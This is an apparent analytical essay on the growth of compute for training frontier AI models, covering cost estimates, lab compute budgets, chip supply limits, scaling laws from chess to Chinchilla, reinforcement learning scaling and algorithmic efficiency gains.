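Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the fivefold trend. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending more and a quarter from cheaper computing. Longer runs count as spending here, since a developer pays for every hour that a chip runs. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor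 to the H100 generation.

In the most detailed public study of training costs, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues covered only models released up to the end of 2023. They calculated costs in several ways, and the results for a single model can differ twentyfold.

| Measure | What it includes | Result | Growth per year since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
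| Amortised cost | Value that chips, servers and network equipment lose during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million for GPT-4 | 2.4× (2.0–2.9×) |
| Cloud price | Hours of chip use at public rental rates | About twice the amortised cost on average | 2.5× (2.1–3.1×) |
| Purchase price | Everything needed to buy the cluster | $800 million for GPT-4 | 2.5× (2.1–3.0×) |
| Whole development | Amortised hardware and energy for experiments and the final run, plus research staff | Staff made up 29–49% of the cost | Calculated for only four models |

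The gap between $40 million and $800 million comes from amortisation, which means charging a run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it uses. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear, keeping 72% of their price after one year. Under their formula, a three-month run is charged about 8% of the hardware's value at the start of the run. The developer can use the chips for something else afterwards, but someone has to buy the whole cluster first, so the purchase price is the better guide to who can afford to train a model. The amortised figure is more useful for judging whether a model was worth training.

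Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. GPT-4.5 offers a rough test of that trend. Combining Epoch AI's figures for its cluster and duration with a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour implies a cost of about $390 million, with a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to February 2025 gives an amortised cost of $220 million, or $440 million when doubled to approximate rental prices. The middle estimate is close to the old trend, but the range is wide enough to fit the faster one too.

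Several things may explain why Epoch AI's current rate of 3.5-fold is higher than the earlier 2.4-fold. The older study covered every kind of model, some of which ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate. Without the TPU models, the rate was about 3-fold. Epoch AI's dashboard does not list the costs behind the newer rate, but fivefold growth in compute divided by 1.49 is 3.4, so the rate appears to include only the cost of computing, not salaries.

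### From one run to a laboratory's budget

GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of OpenAI's final runs from this period but a small part of its computing bill. Epoch AI reconstructed the company's 2024 spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. The total was nearly $7 billion, including $5 billion for research and development. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

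Denain and Wu attributed a tenth of the $5 billion to final training runs. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that tenth, and its cost is uncertain. Even if it cost $1.2 billion, final runs would have taken only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller role for experiments. Based mainly on GPT-3 and two open models of its generation, they assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, including the run itself. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a year's research budget also covers work on later models and on models that are never released. Still, the older range now looks too low for a company at the frontier.

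The compute used in final training runs can be a misleading guide to how much a company is spending on research compute. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown more steadily. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, which means capacity grew fourfold each year. Power only tripled each year, and the rest of the growth came from more efficient chips.

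Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year.

Anthropic's computing power probably grew less than that spending suggests. When chips are scarce, a laboratory that needs them quickly pays more for each one, so its spending can grow faster than its compute. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the quarter's $9.9 billion included $5 billion in short-term commitments, for which Anthropic paid much more than it would have under multi-year contracts. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of the company's revenue, up from 48% in the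 second quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss as its revenue growth slowed.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its compute. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who now heads the company, called for leading developers to slow down together. Within days, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three things outsiders should be able to track. Anthropic's reason is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

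Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, because a single large run can occupy much of the hardware for months. Starting or finishing such a run would change both percentages even if every other team used the same amount of compute. Regular figures over a year or more would be much more useful, especially if outside evaluators could check them, as Anthropic plans.

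### What it takes to keep up

Renting the chips for GPT-4.5's final training run would have cost perhaps $400 million in 2024. That figure excludes the work of finding out what to train, which took most of OpenAI's research compute. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for this work again with each new generation of models. It also needs enough chips to serve its customers, whose payments help fund the next generation.

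Experiments may also have to grow with the final run. A design that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so developers test it at intermediate sizes, which rise with the target size. If a laboratory's final runs grow fivefold a year and keep the same share of its compute, its compute for everything else has to grow fivefold too. The laboratory could instead move chips from experiments to the final run for a while. But if the final run started with 10% of the compute, this could enlarge it at most tenfold, once, and would leave no compute for research on the next model.

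Figures from three companies give little support to the idea that followers can skip experimentation by learning from the leader's published work, its products and even rumours about its methods. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax's share, 23%, fits that expectation, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Z.ai's share is also about 12%, hardly higher than OpenAI's. The followers did spend far less in absolute terms. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million.

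### Why runs will stop getting longer

A developer that starts a run early gets more computing time but has to use today's methods and chips. One that waits can start with better ones. Epoch AI calculated where the benefit of extra time ends, assuming that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together these make a dollar's worth of computing time 4.05 times as useful after a year's wait. For a run that must end on a fixed date, the useful result of training for t years is then proportional to

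t ÷ 4.05ᵗ

This is largest when t = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The best duration for a training run depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year, it would be under six months, and if they improved only twofold, it would be about a year. Faster improvement favors shorter runs because a long run commits developers to older methods while better ones become available.

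The formula also shows that the benefit of a longer run shrinks well before the limit. Going from three months to six doubles the compute but improves the useful result by only about 41%. Going from six months to 8.6 improves it by about 6%, and a full-year run is no better than a six-month one. Developers could therefore reasonably stop at around six months, especially if competitors are about to release a model. Epoch AI thinks this kind of market pressure kept OpenAI from putting more time and compute into GPT-5.

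On current trends, leading runs will reach 8.6 months in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips 1.4 times as fast as they otherwise would, every year, but chips are already in short supply.

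### How far the supply of chips can stretch

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total computing power of all AI chips in existence has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

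The number of installed chips can grow faster than sales for a while if it started small. Suppose the world has 10 chips and buys 20 more this year, tripling the total to 30. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the world buys 50 chips next year and 125 the year after. The total rises to 80 (2.7-fold growth) and then to 205 (2.6-fold). Its growth rate keeps slowing towards 2.5-fold, the growth rate of sales.

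Sales might speed up again. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. But one quarter is too little to establish a trend, and part of the jump came from a switch to a more powerful chip.

Leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip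 in the world in less than three and a half years. They would reach a limit sooner, because Google, Meta and many others also want chips.

The fivefold trend could therefore slow down in two steps.

| What can still grow | Growth in the largest runs, per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and the laboratory's chips | 5× | about 3,100× |
| The laboratory's chips only | 3.6× | about 580× |
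| The laboratory's chips, at the same rate as world sales | 2.5× | about 100× |

Even the slowest of these rates is much faster than Moore's law. But it would be a large change for anyone who had planned on the old trend, and developers might reach that rate before the end of the decade.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle, although the largest laboratories plan to build far more than their profits could pay for. Anthropic has since disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers are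 evidently willing to sign contracts on that scale, but Anthropic's ability to honour them depends on its revenue continuing to grow very quickly.

Once the laboratories' share stops rising, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute grows that fast. With performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, capital spending on AI would need to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world economy at its present size. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. It does not expect progress to stop if that doesn't happen, because constant spending would still add chips every year, each generation of chips would still be better than the last, and laboratories could train new models with the compute they already had.

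## Evidence that more compute improves results

Growth in training compute doesn't by itself show that compute made the models better. To look for a link, some researchers have compared performance with computing power over several decades, while others have trained many models by the same method and changed only the scale. The historical records cover things people care about, such as winning at chess, but much else improved over the same years. The experiments can isolate the effect of scale, but most measure how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do.

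### Long records in chess and other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records for logic-problem solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning software and machine learning. Katja Grace often didn't know what hardware a program had run on, so her basic method was to subtract what faster hardware had probably contributed from total progress. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, so hardware accounted for about half to two-thirds of the progress.

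Chess has one of the longest records of progress. Elo ratings measure the strength of both human players and programs, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. The best programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades. By a rule of thumb on chess forums, doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points, so a doubling every two years would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace attributed about half of the improvement to hardware but warned that the estimates were very noisy.

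Some of the noise comes from hardware and software changing at the same time. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess programs, introduced test computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating on its list jumped. The average program on the list gained 120 points, probably because of the hardware, and the rest of the jump at the top probably came from Rybka. Grace could separate the two effects only because two other rating lists also jumped around then, although their hardware had not changed.

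Grace also cautioned that people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. In machine learning, by contrast, accuracy had been rising more and more slowly in percentage terms, though AI Impacts later added a note that progress had picked up by 2017.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured computing power directly. In five fields, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

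| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 | Error falls by about 0.3°F | 73–94% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing a time trend |
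| Prediction of protein structures | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |

In the fields Thompson and colleagues studied, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time computing power rose tenfold. They conclude that progress in these fields depends on exponential growth in computing power, which will become harder to afford as Moore's law fades.

### Why a shared trend is weak evidence

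The percentages in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem that compute is the main cause of progress. In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so comparing forecast errors with compute is almost the same as comparing them with the date. Anything else that improved steadily would fit the forecast errors about as well.

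Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0°F. At the fitted rate, the growth in computing power accounts for about 2.7 of those 2.8 degrees. Satellites and models of the atmosphere also improved during those 45 years, but the calculation has no measure of those improvements, so the 2.7 degrees includes their contribution.

The oil result has a more basic problem. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, or 5.3 factors of ten. At 43 percentage points per factor of ten, compute would have raised the success rate by 228 points, on a scale that ends at 100. The fit offsets this gain with an assumed 14-point increase in drilling difficulty every year. With two opposing trends this large, a small error in one causes a large error in the other. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies, but two had too few data points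 and the researchers did not trust Chevron's data, leaving only BP. The protein result is fragile too, because about 200 papers yielded usable compute figures for only five systems.

The evidence from chess is stronger, because programmers have tested the effect of hardware directly. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson matched versions of his program Belle that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra level of depth added about 200 Elo points, up to a rating of 2,000, and needed roughly six times the speed. That is about 257 points for ten times the compute, close to the 242 in the historical data. The gains shrank at higher ratings, but the Deep Blue team, whose machine beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase.

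Even in chess, the evidence doesn't settle how much of the progress compute explains. In Thompson, Ge and Manso's data, computing power grew 38% a year. By their estimate of the effect of compute, that growth added about 34 points a year, or nine-tenths of the 37.6 points that programs gained. The rule of thumb that Grace cites gives a similar 30 points a year for hardware, but that is three-fifths of a total gain of 50. The two studies differ more about how fast chess programs improved than about how much hardware added.

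Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a recent chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. This is hard to reconcile with their result, which leaves 12% of the variation for everything except compute. Better algorithms and more compute also work together. Go programs improved sharply in 2006 with a new way of searching for moves, and two years later the developers of the program MoGo ran that method on supercomputers. If a program needs both the method and the machine to reach a given level, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

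Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to engineers' own tests. The US weather agency, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. Owners of these systems also spent heavily on computers, which they would be unlikely to do if more computing power didn't help. This is a good argument that compute helps, but we can learn little from it about how much of the historical progress compute caused, because testing a longer run doesn't show what would have happened without other advances, such as satellites.

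### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on much of the same history to argue more broadly that general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Chess and Go programs designed around an expert's understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on search and, in Go, on learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

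Sutton described a repeating pattern in which researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is personally satisfying, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. OpenAI's leaders had come to a similar view about the importance of hardware two years earlier.

Sutton's essay contains no data, and he chose the examples knowing how they had turned out. It is more persuasive as advice on what kind of method to work on than as evidence that compute is enough. People had to invent each of the winning methods in his examples, and he accepts that modern vision systems still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. The argument also relies on computation getting cheaper over time. Moore's law gives researchers more compute for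 the same money, but a laboratory that wants fivefold growth every year has to pay for most of that growth.

### Experiments with data and model size

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments at the Chinese company Baidu that changed the scale but kept the method the same. They covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers divided each dataset into samples, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that worked best on each sample. The work took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 50 years.

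In all four fields, error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant and b is the exponent, which determines how quickly error falls. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

| Task | Exponent b | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 86% |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 81% |
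| Translation | 0.128 | 74% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 49% |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but real systems improved much more slowly with extra data, and language models improved the slowest. Changing a network's design or the way it adjusted its parameters moved the whole line up or down but hardly changed its slope. For example, one change to the training of character models lowered error by about 5% at every dataset size.

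Hestness and colleagues also expected each line to flatten at both ends, because a model with very little data can only guess, and one with enough data approaches a level of error that no model can beat. That error remains because some of the data is mislabelled or inherently unpredictable. They did not reach that level on any real task. Compute rose only because they increased data and model size, and the study doesn't give a formula for error in terms of compute.

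### How far loss falls when compute rises

Kaplan and colleagues supplied that formula in 2020. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. Their measure was loss, which they calculated by taking the probability a model gave to each correct next token, finding its natural logarithm, reversing the sign and averaging over many tokens. If compute went into models of the best size, loss followed

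L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. The formula fitted across eight factors of ten in compute. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered loss by only a few percent.

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89. Multiplying it by a hundred leaves 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79.

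| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | – | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 15.2% |

Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a little less than the one before and takes ten times as much extra compute. The first improvement in the table takes 9 extra petaflop/s-days and the second takes 90, so the second lowers loss by about an eleventh as much per added operation. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

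The formula can't hold forever, because loss would eventually fall close to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this, though they saw no sign of the curve flattening in the range they tested.

### The revised balance between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that most extra compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

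They estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear low point in between. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

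L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4× the parameters, 1.9× the data |
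| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2× each |
| Nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1× and 3.2× |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9× and 3.5× |

Much of the disagreement with the 2020 result came from how training was scheduled. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on, and a model performs best if this schedule ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through was higher than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. Most of their models were also much smaller, and the best balance between model size and training data seems to shift slightly with scale.

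Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier language model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

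Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out why one ratio can serve for models of very different sizes. If α and β are equal, loss is lowest when the model-size term and the data term are equal, so that

(D ÷ N)^α = B ÷ A

Compute does not appear in this equation. With α at 0.35 and B 2.85 times as large as A, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter for any compute budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that better data lowers this ratio, so the number is less universal than the rule suggests. Developers also exceed it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model for longer than the optimum gives a product that costs less to run. The Swiss Apertus model was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

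The revision matters to anyone deciding whether to buy compute, because Gopher's developers could have trained a clearly better model with the same amount. A scaling law describes what compute achieves with a particular method, and the method used in 2020 had a flaw that nobody had noticed.

### From lower loss to faster progress

These experiments are the best evidence that compute itself improves models. To conclude from them that buying compute accelerates AI capabilities, one needs five further premises:

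1. Loss will keep falling predictably beyond the range researchers have tested.
2. Models with lower loss are more capable at useful work.
3. Developers can find enough data to make good use of the compute.
4. Developers can afford compute that keeps multiplying.
5. Progress speeds up as a result, instead of continuing at the same pace.

The first three would be enough to show that more compute lets a laboratory build a better model. The last two concern the pace of progress over many years.

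### Whether loss keeps falling

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, since the slope can differ between settings. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has a settled explanation of why loss in language models follows a power law. Without one, researchers can't predict where the power law will fail.

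The floor, E, also makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. If E is 1.8 and a model's loss is 2.2, a better model could avoid up to 0.4 of that loss. If α and β are both 0.35 and compute is split equally between size and data, a tenfold increase in compute leaves 67% of the avoidable loss and a hundredfold increase leaves 45%. Total loss falls from 2.20 to 2.07 and then to 1.98, or by 6% and then 4%. The formula from 2020, which has no floor, predicts an 11% fall for each tenfold increase. The two formulas can give similar predictions over a limited range of compute but very different predictions for a run a thousand times larger.

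However, Hoffmann and colleagues' small experiments correctly indicated that a smaller model with more data would perform better, even though Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest fixed budget in their second method. The forecast was impressive, but it only predicted which of two designs would do better, and they had only two runs at Chinchilla's scale. Grok 4 used nearly 900 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so the published experiments from 2020 and 2022 stop far short of today's models. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 cover some of the range in between.

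### Whether lower loss means useful ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can fix software or prove a theorem. A small fall in the average could come with a large gain on difficult material or none. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Test scores also distort the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. The assumed curve is S-shaped, so scores stay near zero while a test is much too hard, rise quickly when capability and difficulty are close, and level off near 100%. On a test with a slope of 4 on this scale, a model 0.55 units below the test's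 difficulty would score 10%, an evenly matched one 50%, and one 0.55 units above it 90%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so steady progress at that rate would take the score from 10% to 90% in two years. A sudden rise or a flat score on one test is therefore poor evidence that capabilities jumped or stalled.

On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much training compute, which fits the belief that larger runs help. But OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods, and o1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI reasoning model, scores 2.16. Pretraining loss would be a bad way to rank GPT-4.5 and o1-mini, because it leaves out what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

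*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes applying reinforcement learning directly to an existing pretrained model. The share of problems from a demanding American mathematics contest that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, without another pretraining run.

This means that pretraining loss no longer tracks ability, but ability still depends on compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute. Performance followed S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, and the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run could be predicted from its early part. Some training recipes had lower ceilings than others, so adding compute would never have brought a poor recipe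 level with a good one. Other choices mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

A ceiling on one set of problems doesn't necessarily limit reinforcement learning in general, because developers can move to harder problems or start from a better pretrained model. Shen and colleagues' experiments with small chess models suggest that developers with larger compute budgets should use a larger share for reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues report that extra compute for initial training was still improving models in 2026. The reinforcement learning results therefore support using more compute, but they give no single exponent for the improvement, which depends on the task and the training recipe. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are the easiest to scale.

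### Whether data runs short

If the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, and that one with ten trillion would need about a hundred times the compute and 216 trillion tokens. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would go from the smaller model to the larger in under three years. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens, so the supply could become tight within a few more years. Hoffmann and colleagues also expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high-quality, and much web text is poor.

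A shortage of new text would reduce the gains from compute gradually. In the example with an avoidable loss of 0.4, model size and data account for 0.2 each. If a developer had no new text and put ten times the compute entirely into a larger model, the loss would fall to 2.09, compared with 2.07 if data could grow too. That is 83% of the improvement possible with more data. With a hundred times the compute, it would be 72%. However large the model became, the 0.2 that comes from limited data would remain. The larger model would also be expensive to run, which is one reason developers have moved toward smaller models trained on more data.

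Developers can stretch the supply of training data by repeating good text or generating artificial text. Reinforcement learning also lets a model produce its own training examples, much as OpenAI's Dota program did in 2017. These methods use more compute to make up for some of the missing data. They work best where the results can be checked, so they are more promising for programming than for subjects in which even experts disagree about what makes a good answer. Hoffmann and colleagues used each piece of text less than once on average, and their formula isn't enough to determine how well repeated or artificial data would work.

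### Whether steady gains become too expensive

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by the same amount, as Thompson and colleagues found in games. If compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.70 factors of ten annually, so progress from compute is steady. Doubling that rate of progress would require compute to grow 25-fold a year. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, progress from compute would fall to 57% of its earlier rate.

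On these assumptions, a laboratory that suddenly obtained ten times as much compute as planned would reach a given model about 17 months earlier than scheduled. To keep that lead, it would have to stay at ten times its original plan, and its progress after the initial jump would be no faster than before.

Steady progress already requires spending to grow exponentially. GPT-4.5's final training run cost perhaps $400 million. If the cost of such runs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, one would cost about $17 billion after three years and $210 billion after five. Companies may be able to pay $17 billion, but $210 billion would require an enormous increase in revenue, and experiments would add to the cost.

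Equal steps in a technical measure can have very unequal value. Grace makes a related point about chess. Doubling a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, so steady gains in Elo correspond to exponential growth in the number of positions the program examines. For language models, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. An increase of 0.55 units, about a year's progress, went with tasks roughly 7.6 times as long. If a model that can work alone for a week is worth far more than one that can work for a day, customers might pay for growing compute even though loss barely moves.

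That reply makes continued spending plausible, but it gives less support to the claim that compute causes acceleration. Ho and colleagues' trend over time reflects better algorithms, data and training methods as well as larger budgets, and a relationship between two measures of ability can't show which input produced the ability.

Progress can speed up temporarily when developers find a new use for compute. If reinforcement learning begins with 1% as much compute as pretraining, developers can multiply it by ten and increase the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase roughly doubles the total, and a third makes it more than five times larger again. The early increases need little extra compute and can come in quick succession, but after that reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the overall compute budget. This may partly explain why capabilities improved faster after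 reasoning models arrived.

A lasting acceleration would probably need a feedback loop. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will speed up dramatically by 2030 if AI systems start to accelerate AI research, and equally plausible that limits on data or energy will slow it down. In the first case, compute would matter because these systems would need chips both to run and to do experiments. But their main contribution would be better methods, which a scaling law doesn't help predict because it measures what happens when the method stays the same.

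## How much compute better algorithms have saved

Developers keep improving their methods, and scaling laws don't account for this. Researchers measure the effect by estimating how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Most estimates for language models put the reduction at about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so it would have contributed more to recent progress than better methods if the lowest estimate is right, but much less if the highest is.

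### Effective compute

Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP for this year's model and five times as much for next year's. In between, its researchers find methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. With this year's methods, matching next year's model would take

5 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The laboratory's training compute has grown fivefold and its methods have become three times as efficient, so its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Because the two gains multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. Compute accounts for ln 5 ÷ ln 15, or 59%, and better methods for 41%. If the methods had become ten times as efficient, effective compute would have grown 50-fold, with 41% of the growth from compute and 59% from better methods.

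Some studies give a halving time instead. A threefold saving each year halves the compute requirement every 7.6 months.

Hardly anyone trains a large new model with old methods, so estimates of effective compute nearly always involve some extrapolation. The example also assumes that the new methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale, and that assumption may be badly wrong.

### Image classifiers and early language models

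Danny Hernandez followed OpenAI's 2018 count of training runs with a study of efficiency, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). He and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed to match AlexNet therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

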